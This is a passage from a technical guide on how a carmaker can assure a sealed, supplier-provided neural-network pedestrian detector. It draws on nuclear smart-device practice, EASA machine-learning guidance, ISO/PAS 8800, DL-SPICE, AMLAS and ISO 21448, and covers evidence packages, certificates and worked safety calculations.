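- Independent confidence-building concerns the finished product. A team independent of the supplier examines it, preferably with different methods from the supplier's own.

Strong evidence on one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the supplier's process has a weakness, the operator must compensate for it with specific work, and cannot also count that work as independent confidence-building. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to have them corrected, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

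Operators usually assess production excellence with a questionnaire called Emphasis, which a consortium of them derived from IEC 61508. *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, by Guerra, Butler and George, describes its use on a temperature transmitter from Moore Industries. The three work at Adelard, a safety consultancy, and were testing the approach that Hitachi-GE proposed for a new British reactor design. After the two sides had agreed on access to secret material, the manufacturer spent a few weeks answering about 400 questions on its quality management, hardware and software, with evidence for each answer. The assessors then spent three days at its premises reviewing the answers with the device's developers.

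Each shortcoming was recorded as a gap. Only the manufacturer can close some gaps, such as a lack of formal version control. If the design documents are missing, an operator with access to the source code can reconstruct the design from it.

### The graded table

Nuclear plants sort their safety systems into three classes, and Class 1 is the most important. Appendix 7 of the guide gives an example of how the evidence for a smart device should increase with the importance of its class. ONR does not treat this example as definitive and judges each case separately.

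| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Below 10⁻³ |
| Production excellence | Methods for SIL 1 | Methods for SIL 2 | Methods for SIL 3 |
| Independent confidence-building | Tests of the device and of the installed system, maintenance records, prior use, manufacturer's pedigree, analysis of hardware failures | All of the Class 3 measures, plus static and dynamic analysis and review of the source code, and independent certification with evidence | All of the Class 2 measures, plus statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment and a review of software tools |
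| If the source code is unavailable | Device may still pass, with a broad range of other checks such as extra dynamic tests | Operator may use statistical testing if all reasonable attempts to get the code have failed | Appendix names no alternative |

Static analysis examines the code without running it, and dynamic analysis examines it while it runs. In statistical testing, the tester draws many test cases at random, in proportion to how often each situation occurs in real use, and infers a failure rate from the results.

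ONR expects an operator to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for every class before choosing the version without source code. An operator that fails to obtain it has to document its efforts and show that it had no practicable alternative. If the code for a Class 3 device is available, ONR expects the operator to analyse it as far as practicable.

Class 3 does not allow a purely black-box case either. The device can pass without its source code, but production excellence still requires evidence of how the supplier developed it. A carmaker with only a data sheet and an encrypted program would not meet British inspectors' expectations for even their least important class of safety system.

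### What access to the code added

The British approach depends on suppliers cooperating, and an early trial showed how much work it takes to get them to do so. For *Justification of Smart Sensors for Nuclear Applications* (2005), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, another Adelard team, asked manufacturers of smart sensors for their software. The negotiations took many months of phone calls, other contacts and talks about confidentiality terms. Two manufacturers handed over code and a third offered to. Once a manufacturer had agreed, it supplied further data, or even the software of other devices, more readily. But the manufacturers knew they were helping a research project run by specialists, and Bishop and colleagues left open whether an ordinary customer would get the same access.

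They analysed one device, a temperature transmitter with 6,000 lines of assembly code (a low-level language close to the processor's own instructions), including comments. Most of the analysis confirmed that the device behaved well. They also found two things that outside tests would probably have missed. One was a function for driving a display, which this model didn't have. The manufacturer apparently used the same code for a whole family of sensors. The other was a small amount of code that the program could never reach. Neither was dangerous, but the display function conflicted with a nuclear software standard, and a full safety case would have had to show that the program couldn't hang waiting for the missing display.

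Access to the code also let the team rule out faults that tests could easily miss. The transmitter stores some numbers in two bytes and updates one byte at a time. If another part of the program reads a number halfway through an update from 255 to 256, it may get 511 or 0. Such a fault might appear once in months of running. The team reviewed every shared variable by hand and found that the program prevented these partial readings. They also calculated the program's worst-case response time, which met the specification even under pessimistic assumptions.

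These results make the black-box tests more useful. As Bishop and colleagues argue, a tester can rely more on such tests when a device behaves predictably, because a device that passed a test will probably behave the same way again. Most of the evidence for predictability came from the architecture and the source code.

In the later Class 1 pilot, Guerra and colleagues went further and used mathematical proof to check that one fairly complex function met its specification. They found nothing to correct. They excluded the device's digital communication link from the assessment because the manufacturer advises against using it during safety duty. They also analysed whether such auxiliary functions could interfere with the temperature measurement. They took each technique only far enough to show it was feasible. They concluded that the assessment would have been impossible without the cooperation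 of the supplier, Moore Industries, and that other suppliers would probably be harder to work with because Moore Industries already knew the nuclear process.

Both studies come from a consultancy that carries out such assessments, and neither uncovered a dangerous fault. They show that code analysis is feasible for small, simple devices and gives assessors stronger reasons for confidence, but they cannot show how many accidents it prevents.

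### Dedication and certificates

At American nuclear plants, by contrast, a product with a safety function should come from a supplier with a nuclear quality programme, but most makers of industrial sensors have none. Commercial-grade dedication lets a plant use an ordinary product if a "dedicating entity" demonstrates that its quality is equivalent. This entity can be the plant, the manufacturer or a third party.

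The dedicating entity identifies the product's critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function. For a pressure sensor, these might include accuracy and response time. The entity then verifies each characteristic by testing the product, surveying the supplier's quality programme, inspecting the work at the supplier's site, or examining the product's performance record. It also takes on continuing duties, such as reporting defects. A third party that dedicates a sensor and sells it as a nuclear-grade item therefore accepts part of the responsibility, whereas in Britain the operator keeps all of it.

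Software made this harder, because accuracy and response time reveal little about hidden faults. The industry therefore added a category called dependability, which covers the development process, design, testing and operating history. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022; I&C stands for instrumentation and control) reports a proposal to simplify the assessment of dependability. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry body, the dedicating entity could accept a SIL certificate and its safety manual as proof of dependability. Industry representatives would regularly observe the organisations that accredit the certifiers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still discussing the idea when the survey was published.

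Other countries have different requirements. In France, a regulator can accept software in important roles without anyone outside the supplier reading the code. The national operator, EDF, instead audits the supplier and requires notice of every change. EDF can give credit for a SIL certificate, but only for the exact version of the device, and not if the certifier relied on prior use. Swedish plants prefer evidence from prior use, and to build up a record they may first install a device where safety doesn't depend on it. In British railways, the company that integrates a signalling system sees the certificates for its parts but often not the safety cases behind them, which the suppliers regard as proprietary. The company's independent assessor can sometimes read the safety cases under a secrecy agreement.

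Butler and colleagues found no sector in which the end user could rely entirely on someone else's assurance. They also found no third-party certificates for off-the-shelf products at the highest integrity levels, and most of the uses they saw were at SIL 2 or below. These precedents give the carmaker no reason to rely on a certificate alone.

### What carries over to a neural network

The sealed detector consists of a conventional program, which prepares each image and carries out the network's arithmetic, and the weights. An assessor with access could do everything to the conventional program that the Adelard teams did to the temperature transmitter. Timing may even be easier to analyse, since many image networks perform the same calculations whatever the picture shows.

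No close equivalent to source-code analysis exists for a network's weights. Guerra and colleagues could prove a function correct because they could specify it mathematically, and nobody can do that for the detector's task. Some tools can prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter a network's output, but they need the weights, work best on small networks, and prove nothing about images of other pedestrians. Unwanted functions are also much harder to find, since a reviewer cannot read weights the way the Adelard team read the transmitter's display routine. Even with full disclosure, therefore, a network could not satisfy the current British expectations for Class 1.

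Statistical testing, the alternative for Class 2, covers only half of the carmaker's problem. ONR accepts it only for systems that act on demand, not for those that work continuously. It therefore suits missed pedestrians, because each person who steps into the road is a separate demand on the brake, but not false braking, because the detector can report a non-existent pedestrian at any moment of a journey. ONR also requires every test to start with the system in an identical state. A detector that tracks people from one image to the next keeps data from earlier images, so the tester would have to reset it before each scenario.

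The detector's complexity is a further difficulty. ONR's framework for smart devices relies on those devices doing fairly little. Canada's nuclear standard similarly allows a case based on testing alone only for simple items in the lowest of its three safety categories. A temperature transmitter turns one reading into one signal, but a camera image contains millions of numbers, so a British or Canadian inspector would have good reason to refuse to extend these allowances to the detector.

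Prior use looks attractive, because a popular detector can accumulate hours faster than any nuclear sensor. But the ISO 26262 argument depends on three conditions that a learned detector rarely meets:

- The component has to stay the same. If the supplier retrains the network every three months, each version gets only 100 hours per car, and the ASIL C total needs 1.2 million cars instead of 300,000. Hours from an earlier version count only if somebody can show that the change didn't matter, which is hard when retraining may have altered every weight.
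- The surroundings have to stay the same. A record from saloon cars in California is weak evidence for a delivery van in Norway, whose camera sits higher and sees more snow.
- Somebody has to notice the failures. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, nobody reports an incident. Unless the cars record such cases and the supplier reviews them, 120 million hours without a report may include many misses.

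Prior use can still support a narrow claim. A fleet with an unchanged detector and the same camera mounting can provide good evidence about false braking if the cars log every automatic braking event, because drivers notice false braking and the log shows when it happened.

Evidence about the supplier's process transfers best to machine learning, but it has to cover different things. Emphasis covers specifications, design reviews and tests because these determine the quality of conventional software. For a neural network, the assessor would need to ask who collected the images, how the supplier checked the labels, which kinds of pedestrian are rare in the data, and whether any test images had leaked into the training data. The work products in ISO/PAS 8800 are a starting point for these questions. No equivalent of Emphasis for trained models has the same standing, so two assessors could ask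 quite different questions and both rate the process excellent.

The same gap weakens the American proposal to rely on SIL certificates. Such certificates work for sensors because certifiers apply the established methods of IEC 61508. Those methods do not cover training a neural network, so even a well-accredited certifier would have to devise much of the assessment itself.

### Bought-in models in aviation

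The European aviation regulator has written objectives specifically for trained models that an applicant did not develop. EASA included them in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which it released in March 2024, when AIN's *EASA Provides More Guidance on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2024) reported on it. The paper is early guidance and not yet a set of binding rules. It has three objectives for reuse:

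- RU-01 calls for an impact assessment before the applicant builds the model into a product. The assessment compares the model's intended behaviour, operating domain and performance with what the new product needs. It also considers the licence and whether the technical documentation is adequate for the required assurance level.
- RU-02 calls for an analysis of the model's functions, to confirm that they suit the requirements and architecture.
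- RU-03 calls for an analysis of functions the applicant will not use, and for preparations to deactivate them.

A detector that also recognises traffic signs shows the limits of RU-03. The carmaker can ignore the list of signs, but it cannot remove what the network learned about signs, because the same weights may help the detector find people.

EASA divides off-the-shelf models into two categories. The applicant has to convert a Category 1 model before it can run on the target hardware. A Category 2 model is a finished program, such as a software library, that the supplier has already verified on a target platform. The sealed pedestrian detector would be in Category 2 if its supplier had done that verification.

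For either category, the applicant must prepare its own test data and verify the running model. It does not have to divide data into training and test sets, because it trains nothing. For seven objectives about the learning process, it can take credit from the supplier's documentation. If that documentation is insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives itself, which it cannot do because it did not observe the training. An applicant in that position could therefore test the model thoroughly and still fail to satisfy EASA.

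When an applicant fine-tunes a bought model on its own images, EASA applies all the learning objectives to the result and still applies RU-02 and RU-03 to the original model.

EASA also sets out what an applicant must repeat when it changes an approved model or moves it to a new use:

| Change | Example | Data work | Learning work | Implementation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New installation | Another airport | Repeat | Repeat most | Repeat most |
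| New application | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New development environment | Newer version of the training software | Final check only | Repeat | Repeat |
| New computing platform | Different processor | Final check only | Final check only | Repeat |

The carmaker could use the same distinctions in its contract. It may be able to handle a new processor by retesting the detector, but it needs the supplier's help if the detector moves to a country with different roads, because much of the work that must be repeated concerns data and training.

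EASA's guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 to comments until 12 August 2026. The announcement describes extensions to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, and mentions no change for bought-in models. EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules through a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07. The ED-324 standard is still a draft. An aircraft company that signs a supply contract now should require the supplier to provide documentation for the seven learning objectives in Issue 02 and to commit to supplying any further evidence on reused models that the final rules and ED-324 require.

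### Technology classes and usage levels

No route in these standards fits the sealed detector completely, so the carmaker also needs a way to judge how far outside them it is. ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a classification for this purpose. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can comply with the existing functional safety standards, because developers can apply their methods directly.
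- Class II technology cannot fully comply, but developers can identify other methods that demonstrate the properties it needs.
- Class III technology cannot comply, and nobody has identified a sufficient set of other methods.

A separate scale describes how the product uses the technology. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of a safety function, but only at A1 can it make decisions automatically. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use to develop a safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by triggering it more often. At level D, the AI is separate enough to have no effect on the safety function.

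The detector is at level A1, because a wrong entry in its list can apply the brakes or leave them off. Its class depends on the evidence. TR 5469 divides the creation of an AI system into acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. To place a network in Class II, someone has to choose the properties it needs at each stage and show that suitable methods have achieved them. The supplier may be able to do this for all three stages, while the carmaker can examine only the outputs. The same detector could therefore be defensible as Class II for the supplier but amount to Class III for the carmaker.

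The scheme in TR 5469 is only an example, so an assessor need not accept this reading. Under this reading, the carmaker has two practical options. It can obtain enough evidence about the data and the training, directly or through an assessor, to support a claim to Class II. Or it can change the design so that a conventional safety function limits what the detector can do, which moves the network towards level C. A limit on automatic braking could do this for false detections but not for missed pedestrians, because a conventional function cannot brake for a person it cannot detect.

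Neither route works if the detector keeps learning after approval. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the detector's behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. Whichever route the carmaker chooses, it should accept one frozen version of the detector, identify it by a digital fingerprint of the delivered file, and treat the next version as a new component until the supplier shows what has changed.

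## Agree with the supplier on an evidence package

The carmaker has the most influence over its supplier before signing the contract. Once the car's design depends on the detector, the supplier has little reason to hand over anything the contract doesn't mention. The two companies therefore need to agree before signing on an evidence package, which is the set of documents, test results and certificates that the supplier delivers in place of the internals.

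### Dividing the work between two companies

ISO 26262 provides for a development interface agreement when companies share the development of a safety-related product. Each company names a safety manager, and the companies agree on who carries out each safety activity, which documents they exchange and who reviews them. For the detector, the agreement might assign the hazard analysis to the carmaker and the labelling of images to the supplier. It might also let the carmaker's assessor read the labelling records at the supplier's offices without taking copies. The standard leaves much of the detail to the two companies, so a carmaker that asks only for a "test report" will probably receive no other evidence.

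An off-the-shelf detector usually exists before any such agreement. Its supplier may have developed it as a safety element out of context, in which case the safety manual lists the assumptions the carmaker must confirm. Elektrobit, a car software company, took this approach with a version of the Linux operating system, and the inspection body TÜV Nord assessed it positively for ASIL B as an element out of context. The driver-assistance company Mobileye is now building Elektrobit's software into a self-driving system, according to I-Connect007's *Elektrobit, Mobileye Announce Collaboration for Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*.

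An assumption about the camera lens shows what can go wrong. Suppose the detector works reliably only when a pedestrian is at least 40 pixels tall in the image. The height in pixels is:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The supplier assumed a lens with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, which makes a child 1.1 metres tall appear 40 pixels tall at 33 metres. The carmaker has fitted a wider lens, with a focal length of 800 pixels, to see cyclists at junctions. The image has the same resolution, but the child now appears 40 pixels tall only when 22 metres away.

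At 70 km/h, the car needs about 27 metres to stop. It travels 3 metres while the braking software waits for five detections in a row, and then brakes for 24 metres. It stops 6 metres short of the child with the assumed lens, but hits the child at about 32 km/h with the wider one. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the detection rate on the data sheet is still correct for the supplier's lens.

If the carmaker notices the mismatch in time, it can fit the lens the supplier assumed, or claim full protection only up to 60 km/h, a speed from which the car stops in about 20 metres. It can also pay the supplier to retrain the detector on smaller figures, and then repeat the affected tests. But the carmaker will notice only if the safety manual gives the 40-pixel limit, because both lenses would appear to fit a description such as "a forward-facing automotive camera". The limit reveals almost nothing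 about how the network works, so the supplier has no good reason to keep it secret.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 describes the evidence that developers should produce for a learned component, but it lets them set the pass marks. Its introduction explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document sets out principles for an assurance argument (the reasoning in a safety case), which each project has to write for itself. A contract that only requires "compliance with ISO/PAS 8800" therefore sets none of the important numbers.

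*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, is a worked example about a stop-sign detector for an automated vehicle on British roads.

Engineers start by setting AI safety requirements. They decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, estimate how many signs the vehicle will pass, and work out how often the detector has to be right in each image. In the example, the detector has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres, and locate the sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position. A detector could meet the 95% requirement, or the 99.5% on the pedestrian detector's data sheet, and still miss some objects in every image, so a buyer should add a limit on misses for each individual sign or pedestrian.

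The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the detector must not report one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the detector must be right in more than 99% of such images, or that it must never report an absent sign with more than 99% confidence. On the first reading, a detector that processes 30 images a second could report a false stop sign about every three seconds. A supplier and a carmaker could sign the contract with different readings in mind, so it should include a worked calculation.

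Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Developers find it convenient for comparing models, but a gain in one kind of accuracy can hide a loss in another, so Hawkins asks for a justification that any model reaching 0.90 also meets the original requirements. The carmaker should ask for that justification and for the separate figures, because missed and false detections lead to different hazards in its analysis.

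The second body of evidence concerns the data-set lifecycle, from setting requirements for the images to collecting, checking and maintaining them. The images have to be relevant to the vehicle's surroundings, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete. Completeness is hard to achieve because the example varies rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it in three or four steps each, which gives 1,728 combinations, though some of these conditions cannot occur together. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or some 1,200 per type, which is too few to cover every combination even if each image showed a different one. The developers fill part of the gap with artificial fog, glare and rain.

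The checks on the images also uncover facts that a buyer would want to know:

- The images come from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads don't have.
- A different camera took them. The developers accept it because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The two lenses in the pedestrian example would also have identical resolution.
- Warning signs for some kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the developers merged them into a single type. That balances the data, but the detector can no longer tell those signs apart.
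- The network started from weights that its developers had trained for an autonomous truck.

Each of these choices may be reasonable, but a buyer who received only the sentence "all data requirements met" would not know about them and could not judge whether they were reasonable for its own car.

Next, for verification, people who took no part in development assemble a separate set of images, with extra extreme cases and difficult combinations such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.9 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the testers' scale, but the carmaker would still need to know how thick a real fog that represents. If the answer is unsatisfactory, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirements, for example by limiting operation to a certain level of fog.

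Once a model is released, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for collecting field data, regularly re-evaluating the assurance argument, and having a procedure for retraining and re-approving the model. Neither company can do this alone, because the carmaker has the cars on the road and the supplier has the means to retrain. The contract should specify how quickly each must report a dangerous miss to the other, and require the supplier to report failures that its other customers find.

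More of the missing numbers may come from a new international project that Chinese and American experts jointly lead. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026), Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says the project's main aim is to set measurable indicators. Li gives a limit for automated driving of one failure in 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. That rate is ten times the highest IEC 61508 allows for dangerous failures at SIL 1, although many of the failures Li has in mind may be harmless.

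### DL-SPICE

American carmakers ran into these problems before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. A working group at USCAR, the joint research body of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, found that suppliers of learned components followed no common guidelines and that carmakers had difficulty validating and accepting the components. Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay (2023) responded in *DL-SPICE* with a template for the documents that should accompany such a component. The name adapts that of Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing how well a company develops conventional software, with "DL" for deep learning.

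The template has eleven sections, from the component's name and function to its monitoring on the road. It covers perception and planning components for driver assistance and automated driving, and assumes that they don't keep learning in use. Much of what the supplier fills in is ordinary engineering information that data sheets often leave out, such as where the camera is mounted, how the image is processed before it reaches the network, and what the component does when there is dust on the lens. The supplier also lists objects likely to fool the component, such as plastic bags full of air and banners with pictures of people, which could make the carmaker's emergency brake stop the car unnecessarily.

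The carmaker also has to describe the vehicle function, its operating domain and the performance it needs, and it may supply sample test images with the correct answers. Carmakers may be reluctant to reveal so much about a future vehicle, but a supplier that knew about the five-image rule in the braking software could have warned the carmaker that the detector tends to lose people for single images.

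Two of the template's requests matter especially for a sealed program. First, the supplier has to verify the code that will run in the car as well as the original model. Engineers usually compress a network to fit the car's processor, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits, and this can change its answers, so test results for the original model don't automatically apply to the encrypted program the carmaker receives. Second, the supplier has to provide samples and statistics of its training and test data if it won't hand over the full sets. Li and colleagues thus accept some secrecy, and they request the number and type of the network's layers but not its weights.

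DL-SPICE is a guideline from the buyers' side. It sets no thresholds, and it was kept light because the field was young and international standards were on the way. It is most useful today as a checklist for the documents in a development interface agreement, used together with ISO/PAS 8800. The latter provides the safety reasoning that DL-SPICE mostly leaves to other efforts.

### What to request and what to accept instead

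A supplier that refuses to deliver an item often has a legitimate secret to protect, and the carmaker can often get most of the same evidence from something less revealing.

| Item | What it proves | Secret it exposes | Less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data specification | The supplier planned for the carmaker's roads, weather and pedestrians | How and where the supplier collects images | Number of images for each condition, with a few samples |
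| Label-error rates | How far to trust the test results and training data | Quality of the labelling work | An assessor relabels a random sample and reports the error rate |
| Results by subgroup | Whether misses cluster, for instance among children or at dusk | Weak spots that a competitor could advertise | Pass or fail against an agreed limit for each subgroup |
| Training records | Test images stayed out of the training data, and the supplier had sound reasons for its choice of model | The training recipe | A signed account of how the supplier split the data and chose the model, which an assessor checks against the records |
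| Architecture | Likely speed and memory use, and whether a second detector has a similar design | Design choices | General type of network, origin of any pre-trained parts, measured response times |
| Weights | Exact identity of the model; they also allow mathematical analysis | The whole product | Digital fingerprint, a running copy, and results of analyses that the supplier or an assessor carried out |
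| Known limits | Where the carmaker has to restrict or protect the function | Weaknesses of the product | None that is adequate |
| Change log | Which earlier evidence still applies | Development plans | Safety-relevant changes only, with new test results for each release |

Even a low label-error rate can undermine the main figure on the data sheet. Suppose the supplier tested its detector on 10,000 labelled pedestrians and it missed 50, which gives the advertised detection rate of 99.5%. If the labellers overlooked another 100 pedestrians, the calculation leaves those out. They were probably hard to see, so the detector may well have missed them too. If it missed all 100, its total is 150 misses out of 10,100, about three times the advertised miss rate. The supplier can disclose a label-error rate without sharing any images.

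The carmaker should insist on a full list of the component's known limits, because its own tests may miss weaknesses the supplier already knows about. A confidentiality clause can keep the list from competitors.

An outside test can replace some of the supplier's own figures for results by subgroup. TÜV SÜD has partnered with the testing company QuantPi, whose platform estimates how an AI system behaves, with confidence limits, without needing the model's parameters or training data. TÜV SÜD intends to use the results as evidence for certification, particularly of machinery. This is promising for a carmaker with a sealed program, but the estimates apply only to situations like those in the tests, and somebody still has to choose and label the test images.

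The carmaker may also receive some items because the law requires the supplier to disclose them, and a trusted third party can inspect others in confidence.

### Which claims fail without an item

Before the carmaker gives up an item, it should check which part of its safety case depends on that item. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), makes this fairly easy. It explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. The method has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has an argument template, which the developers complete with the evidence from that stage.

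Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, list the main documents that go into and come out of each stage. Their version is for systems that learn by trial and error, but most of the documents are the same for a detector that learns from labelled images. With their list, the carmaker can follow a missing document to the claim it supported:

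| Missing document | Claim that fails | What the carmaker can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements and their justification | The training images suit this car and its roads | The detector performed well on the images that somebody tested |
| Development log | The supplier chose the model soundly and kept test images apart | The same, if an independent team made the verification images |
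| Verification results | The model meets its safety requirements | Nothing about performance until the carmaker runs its own tests |
| Integration results and log of erroneous behaviour | The detector works in the car, which can cope with its errors | The detector works on a test bench |

The carmaker has the car and a running copy of the detector, so it can replace the documents in the last two rows with its own work. It can partly compensate for a missing development log by testing the detector on images the supplier has never had. The justification of the data requirements is the hardest to replace. If the carmaker thinks of wheelchair users in the rain, its tests can show that the detector finds them, but they cannot show that the supplier looked systematically for gaps in the data requirements. If the supplier refuses to deliver this document, the carmaker should try to have an assessor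 read it.

No claim in the table requires the carmaker to read the weights. Hawkins used a tool called DeepCert to obtain mathematical evidence about haze, which a buyer with only an encrypted program could not do, but a supplier can run such a tool and deliver the results. The weights are the supplier's most valuable secret and the item the carmaker needs least, so a carmaker with limited bargaining power should use that power to obtain the data documents rather than the weights.

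AMLAS also assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct and leaves their proof to the wider safety case. If the carmaker asks for detection at 33 metres when its car needs 40, even a perfect evidence package will prove only that the detector meets an inadequate requirement.

### How to read a certificate

Suppliers often offer a certificate instead of the evidence the carmaker asked for. The carmaker should check the certificate's scope and whether it names the delivered version. A certificate for the detector's processor, for example, does not cover the network that runs on it. The carmaker also needs to know which lens, speeds and operating domain the assessor assumed, and whether the assessor reviewed the supplier's process or measured how many pedestrians the product misses.

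Two certificates from 2026 show how much these details matter. In March, the inspection company SGS certified MACsec, a product from Synopsys, under ISO/PAS 8800. Synopsys licenses circuit designs to chipmakers, and MACsec encrypts and authenticates data travelling between a car's sensors and computers. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) describes this as the first use of ISO/PAS 8800 for a single component, after earlier uses mainly for whole AI systems or models.

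*World First*, a Synopsys announcement (Suriyanarayanan, 2026), justifies an AI safety certificate for MACsec, which is not a learned model, on the grounds that late or altered sensor data can make an AI system brake too late. That is a fair point, and the certificate could help the carmaker argue that camera images reach its detector intact and on time. But it provides no evidence about whether the detector then finds the pedestrian. A purchasing department that saw "ISO/PAS 8800 certified" on a parts list could easily assume that it does.

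Suriyanarayanan also writes that ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on verified product behaviour, not just development processes. This is hard to reconcile with the introduction, where ISO states that the document sets no detailed requirements for either. The certificate is better evidence that an assessor accepted Synopsys's argument for this product than that the product's behaviour was verified. Synopsys offers it for the automotive variant of MACsec, which also has an ASIL B certificate, so a chipmaker that licensed another variant could not rely on either certificate.

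The documents that come with the product are more useful than the certificate. Synopsys delivers a quality manual, an AI safety analysis, an AI safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report. The carmaker could reasonably demand the same five documents from its detector supplier, since Synopsys provides them for a component that is far easier to specify.

Mobileye's certificate is much closer to the carmaker's product. On 22 October, TÜV SÜD issued its first inspection certificate for the development of automatic emergency braking to Mobileye. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the auditors examined how Mobileye identifies, assesses and reduces the risks that arise when the system works as designed, including risks from the limits of its sensors and perception. They concluded that the development process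 complies with ISO 21448, the standard for performance limitations.

The certificate therefore concerns the right function and kind of hazard, but it covers a process. Gasgoo reports no miss rate, and a company can follow a sound process and still accept a level of remaining risk that suits one car and not another. A carmaker that buys Mobileye's system could use the certificate to shorten its own audit of the supplier's methods, but it would still need results for its own camera position, speeds and roads.

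Headlines can also make an assessment sound stronger than it was. Mobileye wrote in a headline that TÜV SÜD "certifies" the company's safety approach for self-driving vehicles, but in the article it describes a "formal recommendation" of its safety management system, which TÜV SÜD issued in March 2026. The contract for the pedestrian detector should therefore require the assessor's full report, including the conditions and open points, because a certificate or press release may omit both.

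## Find the component's performance limits from outside

The carmaker learns from the evidence package which limits the supplier knows about and will put in writing. It can also use its running copy of the pedestrian detector, a test track and its own cars to look for limits that the supplier left out or never found. ISO 21448, the standard for harm from components that have not malfunctioned, describes how to organise that search. Engineers usually call the subject SOTIF, after "safety of the intended functionality" in the standard's title.

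### The steps of ISO 21448

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the nine clauses of the standard that contain requirements. Their study comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental. For the pedestrian brake, the nine steps would look roughly like this:

| Clause | Step | In the example |
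|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and its design | Brake for people in the car's path at up to 70 km/h, by day and night |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | Decide how rarely the car may brake for nothing |
| 7 | Look for limitations and triggering conditions | Discover that the detector loses people in dark coats |
| 8 | Modify the function | Add a radar, or have the supplier retrain the detector |
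| 9 | Plan the tests | Choose track tests, simulation and road driving, with a pass mark for each |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Test dark coats again |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive on public roads and see what else goes wrong |
| 12 | Judge whether the function is safe enough to release | Review all the results |
| 13 | Monitor the function in use | Collect misses from customers' cars |

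After a modification under clause 8, the engineers repeat the process from clause 5. Secrecy causes the most trouble at clause 7, which calls for a systematic search for weaknesses in the specification and the implementation, because the carmaker has never seen the implementation.

At clause 6, ISO leaves the number to the carmaker, but an annex works through an example for false braking. In the example, the car may not brake for nothing more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the benchmark:

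distance between collisions = distance all vehicles travel in a year ÷ rear-end collisions in that year

Suppose a country's vehicles travel 720 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. The car may then brake for nothing once in 2.4 million km. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is strict, since most false braking hurts nobody. If another vehicle is close behind in 40% of cases, and its driver fails to avoid the car in 25% of those, only one false braking in ten ends in a collision, and the limit becomes one in 240,000 km. They also point out that the calculation errs toward leniency by ignoring the rear-end collisions that automatic brakes don't prevent. A brake that prevents half of them should arguably get half the allowance, or one false braking in 480,000 km.

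The contract has to state which of these figures is the acceptance criterion, because ISO 21448 doesn't specify it. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard applies the term "acceptance criterion" to hazards, hazardous behaviour and the function as a whole without defining each use. If the carmaker means the figure for false braking and the supplier thinks it means the one for collisions, their criteria will differ by a factor of ten.

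### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and the detector finds them | Area 2: an adult in a dark coat crosses in the rain, and the detector misses them |
| Unknown | Area 4: someone crosses on stilts, which nobody has thought of, and the detector would find them | Area 3: someone crosses carrying a mattress, which nobody has thought of, and the detector would miss them |

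Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They shrink area 2 by changing the function until a known scenario no longer causes dangerous behaviour, which moves the scenario into area 1. They shrink area 3 by testing, which first moves scenarios into area 2. A good test campaign can therefore make area 2 grow for a while, and a manager who judges the project by the number of open problems will wrongly conclude that it is getting worse.

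Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) emphasise in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area is the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. If the supplier fixes the mattress and fifty other oddities but leaves the dark coats, area 2 becomes much smaller, but the roads are hardly safer.

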